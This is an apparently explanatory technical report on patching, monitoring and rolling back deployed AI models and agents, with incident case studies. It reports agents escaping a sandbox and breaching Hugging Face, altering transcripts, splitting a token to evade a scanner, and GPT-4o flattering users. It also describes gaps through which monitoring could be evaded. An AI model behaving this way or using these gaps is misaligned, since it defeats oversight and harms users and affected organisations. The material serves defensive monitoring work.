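When a language model processes a token, each attention layer turns the token's activations *x* into a key *W*ₖ*x* and a value *W*ᵥ*x*, which the server stores in the KV cache. For each later token, the layer calculates a query and compares it with all the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter. After a weight update, the layer compares queries from the new weights with stored keys from the old weights, although the two sets of weights were not trained to work together.

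The cache can be very large. Its size per token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

where the 2 counts the key and the value, a KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key. For a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

An agent with 100,000 tokens of context therefore has about 33 GB of stored entries. Ten such agents on one server copy have 328 GB.

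The lighter changes affect the cache too, except for decoding rules, which act after the model has finished its calculation.

| Change | Entries that no longer match |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Everything after the first edited word |
| Decoding rule | None |
| Steering vector | Those in layers after the steered one |
| Adapter | Nearly all, if it alters the early layers |
| Full replacement | All |

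A server can detect an edited prompt automatically because it finds reusable entries by comparing text. Engineers can avoid most of the reprocessing by adding the new instruction at the end of the conversation instead of the beginning. A weight change is more dangerous because the text stays the same. vLLM identifies blocks of stored entries by a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't cover the weights. Even a new request could therefore reuse entries from the old model unless engineers clear the cache or mark requests with the weight version.

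The cleanest option is to discard the cache and have the server process each agent's text again with the new weights. At an assumed 10,000 tokens a second, this takes 10 seconds for an agent with 100,000 tokens of text, and 100 seconds for ten such agents on the same copy. The text itself doesn't change, so if the old model wrote a plan to try the test password on other systems, the new model may still follow it.

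Finishing current answers on the old weights avoids mixing versions within an answer, in line with version consistency. If a copy of the model has to hold both sets of weights, a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each needs another 140 GB of memory. Alternatively, the copy can refuse new requests until its current answers are complete. Both methods only postpone an agent's reprocessing until its next model call. To avoid reprocessing altogether, the agent would have to stay on the old weights, with their harmful behaviour, until its task ended.

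Continuing with a mixed cache is fastest because the server reprocesses nothing. After the agent with 100,000 tokens of context generated another 1,000 tokens, 99% of its cache entries would still come from the old weights.

### Measurements from reinforcement learning

The best evidence on mixed caches comes from training. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and sent new weights to the generating servers after every training step, even in the middle of an answer. The servers paused briefly and kept the caches they had computed with the old weights. Training reached the same average reward about twice as fast as a conventional method that generates a large batch of answers before each round of training. This comparison is partly an estimate, because the team measured the conventional method's generation speed on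 fewer machines and scaled it up.

In a separate test, they measured how much switching weights partway through an answer changed the model's output. They saved the weights after each training step and generated answers of up to 2,048 tokens, moving to the next saved weights roughly every 64 tokens. They then compared the token probabilities with those of the newest weights alone. Answers written with changing weights stayed close to the newest model, and keeping the old cache instead of recalculating it increased the difference only slightly. Answers written entirely with old weights differed more, and the difference grew with the number of training steps those weights were behind.

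The final model also solved 84.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with about 82% for a similar project with the same base model. Two later projects adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating weights without clearing the cache or pausing made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy. *Motif 3* (2026) pauses briefly but also keeps the cache.

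This is encouraging for small updates like a single training step, which changes the weights very little, but a safety patch has to change behaviour noticeably to be useful. The answers in the test were also only about a fiftieth as long as the agent's 100,000-token context. A difference that is small on average could still matter in the rare situation the patch is for.

Training can also compensate for stale answers. *Motif 3* compares how likely each token was under the old and new weights, then scales that token's influence on training by a factor between 0.2 and 5. A live service can't compensate this way because the agent may already have run the command by the time the calculation is done. Until someone tests mixed caches with safety patches, discarding the cache seems the better choice after an incident, and it adds only 10 seconds per agent.

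Among the training tools, vLLM can also report which weight version produced each stretch of an answer, and SGLang can report which version produced the prompt entries it reused from the cache. An investigator could then find the exact token at which a patched model took over. But the operator supplies the version labels and vLLM doesn't check them, so a mistyped label would create a convincing but false record.

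### Tests of safety patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a patch that works like a system prompt but uses 50 artificial tokens instead of words. The numbers that make up these tokens are learned in training, and the server places the tokens before the user's text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the patch has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

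To train it, they collected answers from a safer reference model. The patched model first learned to imitate these answers, then to prefer them to the original model's unsafe ones. The original model's weights stayed fixed. The team tested the patched model on prompts that often lead models to write abusive text, generating 25 answers per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer.

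| Model | Original | With the instruction "Generate safe responses" | With the patch | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The patch worked far better than the written instruction, and on two of the models it did better than the reference it had learned from. It also reduced toxicity on a second set of prompts not used in training. But the text became less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose by 25% for Llama-2, 38% for Aya and 79% for Llama-3. Arif and colleagues report that the two Llama models' results on a broad knowledge test changed only slightly.

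On Llama-2, the patch reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a rank-16 adapter. The patch added 2.5% runtime overhead, while the adapter added 24%. If these results hold for larger models, the patch is the better emergency measure, and the adapter is worth its extra overhead only when the additional four percentage points matter.

The comparison with software patches fails when a model needs more than one patch. The team trained separate patches for toxicity and gender bias on Llama-2. With the toxicity patch alone, 43% of prompts in this test still produced a toxic answer, compared with 12.5% in the main experiment. Averaging the two patches raised the figure to 100%, while placing a newly trained bias patch after the toxicity patch gave 83%. The best compromise was to continue training the toxicity patch on both problems, which gave 58%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion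 that patches can be combined by simply concatenating them. A company would probably have to retrain and retest its patch for every new fix.

The bias patch alone appeared to eliminate toxicity, but its output was highly repetitive. An operator who tracked only toxicity would have missed this and judged the patch excellent.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) tested steering as a repair for adapters with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The team trained adapters on mathematics problems and poisoned 5% of the examples. Across five kinds of backdoor and three models, steering gave the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, and the models remained competitive on the original task. Steering doesn't alter the adapter, so removing the steering would bring the backdoor back.

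Whether removal restores the original behaviour depends on where the change is stored. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, measures recovery as

*RF* = 1 − *D*(original, restored) / *D*(original, changed)

where *D* is the difference between two models' output probabilities. If a change produces a difference of 0.5 and 0.1 remains after its removal, *RF* is 0.8. In his experiments, unloading an adapter restored the original behaviour to within numerical precision, while models with directly altered weights still differed after an attempted reset.

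The result follows almost by definition, because an adapter doesn't change the original weights, so unloading it leaves them exactly as they were. Konduru accepts that altered weights can also be restored from a saved copy. Engineers therefore have good reason to save a copy before changing the weights. They also have good reason to avoid merging an adapter into the weights and subtracting it later, because rounding can leave small differences. These comparisons cover only the model. An agent that worked under the patch for an hour still has that hour's text in its transcript, and it still has cache entries from the patched model unless the server clears them.

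### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a routine update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday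 morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

OpenAI could change the prompt within hours of deciding to act, while replacing the model took another day. Loading the weights probably took little of that time. OpenAI says it went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It took longer to detect the problem than to make either repair. The tests before release and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

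It is much harder to tell how well the prompt worked. OpenAI says it aimed to mitigate much of the harm, but it doesn't report any measurements of the new prompt with the faulty model. The rollback began the next day, so any later improvement could have come from either change. The prompt may also have affected the restored model, which didn't have the fault the prompt was meant to correct.

The cause of the flattery is uncertain for a similar reason. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Returning to the old model fixed the problem, but it removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI could not tell from the fix which change was responsible.

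OpenAI could have separated the effects of the prompt and the rollback by testing both models with each of the two prompts on the same saved conversations. These tests can run offline, so they don't have to delay the repair, but the company has to keep the faulty model and both prompts after the service stops using them.

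## Testing a new monitor on live traffic before it can block

A trial on a small number of users didn't reveal GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it. A gradual release of a monitor can miss problems in the same way, so engineers need to decide beforehand what to measure and which results would make them stop the release.

### Five stages

The table shows how the engineers in the hypothetical case could release the credential monitor. The pattern comes from ordinary software, and the percentages are only examples.

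| Stage | What the monitor does | What to measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judges recorded transcripts | Crashes, verdicts on known incidents, time per event | A crash or a missed incident |
| Shadow mode | Judges live events but can't block | Share of events received, delay, actions it would have blocked | Missing events, a growing queue or many harmless actions among the would-be blocks |
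| Small share | Blocks in 1% of sessions | Wrongly blocked requests, failed tasks, agents' reactions to a block | A clear rise in wrong blocks or failed tasks |
| Wider release | Blocks in 10% of sessions, then 50% | The same, separately for each customer and tool, plus server load | A problem in any large group, or overloaded servers |
| Enforcement | Blocks everywhere and fails closed | Monitor outages and the work they interrupt | Outages that do more damage than the misconduct |

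Replay is the safest stage because the monitor's verdicts can't affect a customer. Engineers should grade each miss by what the action could have done, even if it did no damage. When OpenAI reran its long-horizon model with new safeguards, one of the misses it judged low in severity was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but it could have been serious on a machine that was moving a payment database.

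A monitor in *shadow mode* runs on live traffic and records verdicts but can't block anything. Engineers should first check whether it receives all the traffic it is meant to monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could postpone the review indefinitely by never returning control to the user, and two client-controlled request headers could switch it off. At Anthropic, a METR researcher found that a bug had left calls to subagents unreviewed. Counting the monitor's alerts wouldn't reveal these gaps, so engineers have to compare the number of events it received with an independent count, such as one from the harness's own log.

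Shadow mode also gives the monitor time to collect its state, as long as the engineers later turn on blocking in the same process.

However, shadow mode can't show how an agent will react to a block. The OpenAI model that split an authentication token, for example, would have had no reason to do so if the scanner had only recorded its first attempt. Engineers can observe such reactions only by turning on blocking for a small share of sessions. They should assign whole sessions to the trial, because an agent whose calls alternate between blocking and non-blocking versions might get a blocked call through by retrying it.

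### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the service wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests, and the engineers want to know whether the new monitor doubles this to 0.2%. They compare sessions that have the monitor with sessions that don't. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.002:

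*n* = 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

On average, one group would have about 24 wrong blocks and the other 47. At 100 requests a second, a trial on 1% of the traffic takes about six and a half hours to collect 23,500 requests, while a trial on 10% takes 39 minutes. People have to decide which blocks were wrong, but they only need to read the blocked requests.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, which is a poor assumption for agents. If a monitor misunderstands one agent's task, it may wrongly block many of that agent's calls. With *m* requests per session and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

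1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 200 requests per session and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 11, so the engineers need about 257,000 requests in each group and the 1% trial takes almost three days.

Shadow mode can reduce the number of requests needed when the new monitor replaces an old one, because both can run on the same requests and only their disagreements matter. If the new monitor repeats all the old one's wrong blocks and adds one more per 1,000 requests, about 8,000 independent requests are enough, because they should produce around eight disagreements, all in the same direction. If the two monitors were equally good, the chance that even six disagreements would all go in the same direction is about 3%.

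Engineers will want to check the results before the trial is over. If they test for a difference at ten evenly spaced points and use the 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. A false alarm only delays the release, so it's reasonable to stop early on a bad result but wait for the full sample before expanding. Severe faults appear much sooner. If a monitor wrongly blocks 5% of requests, it has a 99.4% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of the first 100.

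### Rare harms and planted test cases

The same method doesn't work for harmful actions that the monitor misses, because they produce no alert for anyone to review. They may also be too rare to appear in the sample. If one request in a million involves real misuse of a credential, a sample of 23,500 requests has only about a 2% chance of containing one.

The formula requires about 200 such cases per monitor to distinguish a monitor that catches 90% of them from one that catches 80%. If one request in a million is such a case, collecting 200 takes 200 million requests per monitor, or 23 days of the service's entire traffic. Someone would also have to find the 200 cases by another method.

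Reading a random sample of the requests that the monitor allowed reliably finds only common misses. If people read 3,000 of these requests and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one harmful action per 1,000 allowed requests. That limit is a thousand times higher than the rate of misuse in the example.

Engineers can plant test cases whose correct verdict they know. For example, they can put a fake password in a configuration file and have a script read it and use it on an unrelated test server. If the monitor catches all of 300 such cases, the engineers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of cases of that kind. They should also vary the cases, for example by splitting the password into fragments or waiting until the harness has shortened the agent's context. Sending a few cases through the live service every hour also tests whether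 the monitor is still connected. The log has to label these cases so that an investigator doesn't mistake a test for an incident, but the monitor mustn't have access to the label.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents. In some simulations, advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitors, which is a harder test than a script with a fake password.

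Planted cases can still give too favourable a result. A live agent may recognise an artificial situation and behave better than usual, which OpenAI calls "eval-awareness". A fixed script avoids this because it performs the forbidden action every time, but real misconduct may look quite different. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A 99% result on planted cases is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement for release.

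### Running two versions side by side

When engineers update an existing monitor, they also need to know whether the update preserved its state. Mvedsua, a system Luís Pina and colleagues presented in 2019, checks this for ordinary servers by running the old and new versions together. It builds on Kitsune, the updating system for C programs described earlier.

1. Mvedsua copies the running process. The original, called the leader, continues to serve users while the copy, called the follower, installs the update and converts its data.
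2. During the conversion, Mvedsua records the leader's system calls, such as reading a request or sending a reply, and stores them with their results in a buffer.
3. The follower works through the buffer. It receives the same inputs as the leader, and Mvedsua compares its replies with the leader's instead of sending them to users.
4. If the follower crashes or gives an unexpected reply, Mvedsua ends it, and the leader continues with its data intact. Programmers write rules in advance for differences that the update is supposed to cause.
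5. If the replies agree for long enough, the operator makes the new version the leader. The old version follows for a while in case something goes wrong, and then the operator ends it.

Pina and colleagues tested running the old and new versions of a program together during an update, using the data stores Redis and Memcached and the file server vsftpd. They reported much shorter pauses during updates, little overhead when no update was in progress, and successful recovery from several kinds of update error. Running both versions adds more overhead, so operators should do it only during the trial period.

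The pause stays short only if the buffer is large enough. If users sent 10,000 requests a second during a conversion that took 15.3 seconds, as Kitsune's did for Redis, 153,000 requests would collect in the buffer. If the buffer filled before the conversion finished, the leader would have to wait, and users would notice a pause again.

Nobody appears to have tested Mvedsua on AI monitors, but it suits monitors with fixed rules quite well. Suppose an update loses part of the monitor's credential list. If the agent tries to misuse one of the missing credentials, the old version blocks the action and the new one allows it, which reveals the mistake. If the agent never tries this during the trial, the mistake stays hidden, so the engineers should also compare the two versions' lists directly.

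A reviewer model is harder to compare because it may give different answers to the same transcript. Engineers first have to run the old reviewer twice on the same transcripts. If the two runs differ on 2% of them, a 2% difference between the old and new reviewers isn't evidence of a fault.

Comparing two live agents this way would be even harder. Once the follower made a tool call that the leader hadn't made, it would need a result that the leader never received. It would have to either stop or carry out the action itself, and a second agent moving the same payment database could do serious damage.

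### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitor that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. In July 2024, CrowdStrike tested new versions of the monitor's code on its own staff and then on early adopters before the general release. Files of detection rules skipped these stages because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file went to Windows machines around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

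CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule defined with 21 input fields, when the monitor's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the monitor never had to read it. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a particular value there, so the monitor tried to read past the end of its input list, and Windows crashed. On Linux, the kernel's verifier would normally have rejected an eBPF program with this fault.

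Several tests had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules before release was written on the wrong assumption that the monitor would supply 21 inputs. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked in production, but this gave CrowdStrike false confidence because none of them used the faulty field.

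A release to a small group of machines would probably have revealed the problem within minutes, since the crash came at the next relevant notification from Windows. Withdrawing the file helped only the machines that hadn't yet received it, and many others were restarting and crashing repeatedly. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the Windows monitors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The number online normally varies by about 1%.

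CrowdStrike then added a check to stop the monitor from reading past the end of the list, and tests that require a specific value in each field. It now releases new rules to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, with time in between to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### Cloudflare's feature file of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its monitors uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model requires a feature file, which lists the traits used to make that estimate. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network.

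As Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that built the feature file then returned duplicate rows, because it didn't specify which database to read. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the monitor's limit of 200. From 11:28, much of Cloudflare's network returned errors instead of web pages.

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but the feature file that depended on it went to the whole network at once. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose. Only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to fail at about the same time. They might have found the pattern sooner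 if each error report had included the version of the feature file.

The effect also depended on which proxy (the software that handles web requests) a customer's traffic used. The newer proxy returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away many real visitors. A team that measured only errors would have missed the incorrect scores. During a staged release, engineers should also track the distribution of verdicts, since a sudden change to the same score for every request is easy to detect.

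Recovery took much longer than the spread. At 14:24, engineers stopped generating new files and confirmed that an older one worked. They then sent it to the whole network and forced the proxy to restart. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began, and everything was working by 17:06.

Cloudflare did not test each new file on a few machines before sending it to the rest. Its published list of planned repairs included checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, but didn't mention staged release. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another change sent to the whole network at once caused a shorter outage.

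### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested its expanded monitors on recorded activity from the incident that led to the Hugging Face breach. Business Today reports that in the test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told ANI that it believes the warning would have given its staff enough time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

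The result is useful evidence that the monitors can recognise this kind of activity, and 30 hours is a large margin. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying the incident, so it may have tuned the monitors, even unintentionally, to the case it then tested them on. An incident that the developers hadn't studied would be a better test. A single replay also can't give a detection rate, and because it covers only misconduct, it can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms on ordinary work.

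The replay also doesn't show that the newer monitors are better than the older ones. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's August claim that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that OpenAI's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If these claims are right, the main problem in July was that OpenAI hadn't switched on its existing monitors for those evaluations.

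The test was possible only because records had survived, and some of those records may be unreliable. According to Henry, METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. If an agent removes the evidence of its escape from a transcript, the monitor may miss the escape in a replay even though it would have caught it live. If the alteration itself looks suspicious, the monitor may raise an alert earlier in the replay than it would have in the live run.

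Even a correct alert might not have stopped the agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. A more complete test would send the replayed alert to staff who don't know it's a drill and measure how long they take to stop the agents. OpenAI's live detection in September is better evidence of how staff respond, because a person began reviewing the alert within minutes.

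### When the fix is urgent

Staged release leaves most users unprotected while the engineers collect data. In the hypothetical case, the agent has four hours of work left at hour six. A 1% trial needs at least six and a half hours, so the agent would probably finish before the monitor could block anything. Cloudflare similarly sent its feature file everywhere at once because attackers change their methods quickly.

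The usual reply is that engineers can start recording on all traffic immediately and phase in blocking. They then learn about misuse across the whole service, and the monitor starts collecting its state. Investigators also have a more complete record if something goes wrong.

A monitor that can't block can still crash the system it runs on. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, but it crashed millions of machines. A monitor that only records can be deployed everywhere at once if it reads a copy of the log on separate machines, where a crash can't affect the agents. A hook in the harness or a sensor in the kernel doesn't have that protection, so it needs a short trial on a few machines even when it can't block.

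That trial can be quick. Crashes and overload often appear within minutes, but measuring a small rise in wrong blocks takes hours or days. In an emergency, engineers can replay recorded traffic, run the monitor on a few machines for perhaps ten minutes, and then start recording everywhere. They can turn on blocking first for agents that have both a credential and outside network access, where a missed action could do the most harm. This protects the riskiest sessions sooner but makes the statistical comparison less reliable, because the agents with blocking turned on are no longer similar to those without it.

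A monitor that only records doesn't stop an agent that is misusing a password now. Until the other agents have the monitor, the engineers can apply to them the cruder rule described earlier, which limits each sandbox to the connections its task needs. They can also restrict access to the model instead of rushing the monitor, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

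## Withdrawing a monitor and rolling back

Suppose the credential monitor is set to block on all 200 server copies when the agent, now eight hours into its task, tries to log in to the new payment database. The monitor wrongly classifies the database's password as foreign to the task and blocks the login. Other customers' agents hit the same fault, and the engineers decide to remove the monitor until they can repair it. Killing its process would immediately end the wrong blocks, but it would also destroy part of the incident context and might break something that depends on the monitor.

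### A withdrawal in seven steps

Withdrawing a monitor in a slower sequence of steps keeps the evidence and makes it possible to roll back. It combines practices from ordinary software, and nobody appears to have tested the full sequence on AI agents.

1. A person outside the monitored system authorises the withdrawal. The authorisation names the monitor's exact version, the reason, and a date by which someone has to decide whether it comes back. Without a date, a temporary withdrawal easily becomes permanent, because nothing visibly fails while the monitor is away.
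2. The engineers turn off blocking but keep recording, which returns the monitor to shadow mode. This ends the harm to users within seconds, so nobody has to rush the remaining steps. The harness must also stop waiting for the monitor's verdicts, or the agents will hang later.
3. They let requests in progress finish. A request that passed one of two paired checks may still need the other. For an agent, the engineers wait for the current tool call and any scripts it left running, up to a deadline, and give a person the list of whatever is still unfinished.
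4. They save the monitor's state with the number of the last event it judged, and pass every pending alert to a person. They do this after step 3 because the last requests can still change the state. If the monitor is unstable, they should make an extra copy at the start.
5. They detach the monitor, so that it receives no more events, but leave it in memory. If the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake, they can attach it again in seconds and replay only the events it missed.
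6. They confirm that the remaining cover works. Planted test cases show whether another monitor catches the misconduct, and ordinary requests show whether the service runs properly without the monitor. A trial on a few machines before step 5 makes surprises less likely.
7. They unload the code and free the memory, perhaps a day later. This step comes last because it is the hardest to reverse. It can also affect work in progress, as when Erlang kills processes that still run the code it removes.

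If the monitor is crashing the machines it runs on, the first steps take too long. The engineers should copy its memory if they can do it in a few seconds, then detach it immediately.

### What the engineers lose by detaching first

When the engineers decide to remove the monitor, its memory holds a list of 30 credentials that the agent has read. Twenty-six of them also appear in the transcript. Background scripts read the other four, and the monitor detected these reads through a kernel sensor whose events nobody stored.

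The monitor also has an unsent alert. Two minutes ago, one of the scripts sent the test database's password to an unfamiliar address. The monitor groups its alerts and sends them every five minutes to avoid flooding the security team. One tool call is waiting for a verdict.

If the engineers kill the process now, nobody receives the alert. A replay of the transcript can recover 26 credentials but not the other four. The waiting tool call hangs or runs unchecked, depending on how the harness treats a missing verdict. Anything else the script sends goes unrecorded. An investigator who opens the log a week later will find two hours of monitoring and no alert about the script. They could easily conclude that the monitor had judged it harmless.

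With the longer procedure, the alert reaches a person by step 4. The engineers might then decide to repair the monitor without removing it.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Removing a monitor can break a service even if the monitor only records, so the service is worth testing afterwards. Cloudflare's second outage in three weeks began when engineers switched off a testing tool that had no effect on customer traffic.

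To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare (2025) began increasing how much of each web request its firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. It rolled out the change gradually. An internal tool that tested new firewall rules before customers received them, much like shadow mode, couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off.

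Cloudflare's engineers did this with a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They followed the written procedure, and the company had used the switch in several earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped that other set, but because of a fault that had been in the code for years, a later piece of code still tried to use the missing result and produced an error.

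The kill switch used the system that sends changes to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. From 08:47 UTC, nearly all requests failed for customers on the older of Cloudflare's two proxies who used its managed firewall rules. Their sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back a minute later.

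Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches, arguing that operators cope better with the unexpected when they have more ways to change a running system. That seems right, and the outage is a reason to test each kill switch beforehand on every type of rule it can disable, rather than to give kill switches up. No emergency required the engineers to remove the tool everywhere at once, so they could have removed it gradually without harm. In a plan of 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) put work on containing such errors ahead of all other work.

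### Fail-open and fail-closed

A monitor can also crash, leaving the harness or gateway to act without a verdict. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which a service receiving 100 requests a second gets about 259,000 requests. The service either lets them all through unchecked (fail-open) or blocks them all (fail-closed).

Failing closed becomes more disruptive with each monitor in the chain. If a request must pass four such monitors that fail independently, the service stops for

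(1 − 0.999⁴) × 43,200 minutes ≈ 173 minutes

a month. Failing open looks cheap in comparison if harmful requests are rare. If one request in a million is harmful, the service would let through about one every four months. But this assumes that misuse and crashes are unrelated. An attacker who knows how to crash the monitor will do so just before the harmful request, and an agent that is able to disable it might do the same.

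Failing open is therefore defensible when a missed action does little damage, when someone can undo it, or when another monitor covers the same risk. It also makes sense where an interruption is dangerous, as in some medical systems. Cloudflare plans to fail open when a configuration file is corrupt. Its software will record the error, then return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. Most websites are better off with more bots for a few minutes than offline for that time. Cloudflare expects some services to let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

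Failing closed is defensible when the action can't be undone or when someone could cause the failure deliberately. It also tends to disrupt an agent less than a website, because an agent can wait at its next tool call with its memory intact, while a visitor who gets an error page may leave. The exception is an agent doing something that shouldn't stop halfway, such as transferring payment records.

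The engineers can choose a different setting for each type of action. In the hypothetical case, the harness could fail open when the agent reads source code and fail closed when it uses a credential or opens an outside connection. People complain within minutes when a fail-closed monitor crashes, but a fail-open monitor can be down for weeks before anyone notices, so the harness should log every action that goes ahead without a verdict.

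### Why old code isn't enough

The obvious remedy for a bad update is to roll back to the earlier version. Reloading the old code is usually simple, but dealing with the data is harder because the new version has been changing it. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 failed upgrades of eight widely used systems and traced about two thirds to versions with incompatible assumptions about shared data. A rollback can expose the same incompatibilities because the old version has to work with data the new one changed, and developers rarely test updates in that direction.

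An update converts the old state *s* into *T*(*s*). To go back, engineers need a second state transformer, *U*, which converts new states into old ones. Immediately after the switch, a rollback loses nothing if

*U*(*T*(*s*)) = *s*

for every old state *s*. This is impossible if *T* discards information, since two different old states may then have the same new form.

Even a *U* that is perfect in this sense may fail an hour later. Suppose version 1 of the credential monitor keeps a list of passwords, while version 2 also keeps the purpose of each password and tracks temporary access tokens that agents create with them. During the hour, an agent creates such a token. Version 1 has no entry type for tokens. If *U* drops the token, version 1 will not stop the agent from misusing it. If *U* records it as a password, version 1 may go on enforcing rules about it long after it has expired. *U*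 also drops the purposes, so engineers who later return to version 2 will not have them unless they saved a copy.

Restoring the state that version 1 had at the switch avoids the conversion but leaves out every credential that agents have read since. The engineers can fix this by replaying the events of the past hour to version 1. At the rates in the earlier handover example, that means 180,000 events and a catch-up time of

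180,000 / (2,000 − 50) ≈ 92 seconds

This is probably the best method for a monitor with a complete log. Alternatively, version 2 can keep its data in both formats until the engineers are confident that they won't roll back. That makes the rollback almost immediate, but version 2 has to do extra work in the meantime.

Rollback also can't take back a password that version 2 wrongly let an agent send to a stranger. The engineers can only compensate, by taking a new action that offsets the old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed this for long database transactions in 1987. They divided a transaction into steps and paired each with a compensating step, so that a system could cancel a booking it had made an hour before. The engineers can compensate for the leaked password by changing it, but the stranger may already have used it. They can compensate only for actions they have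 a record of.

### Rolling back or repairing forward

The alternative to rollback is a *forward fix*, a further update that corrects the faulty one. Suppose the credential monitor wrongly blocks 5% of requests on a service that handles 100 a second. That is 300 wrong blocks a minute. If removing the monitor takes two minutes and a forward fix takes 90, the monitor wrongly blocks 600 requests before it is removed, or 27,000 before it is fixed.

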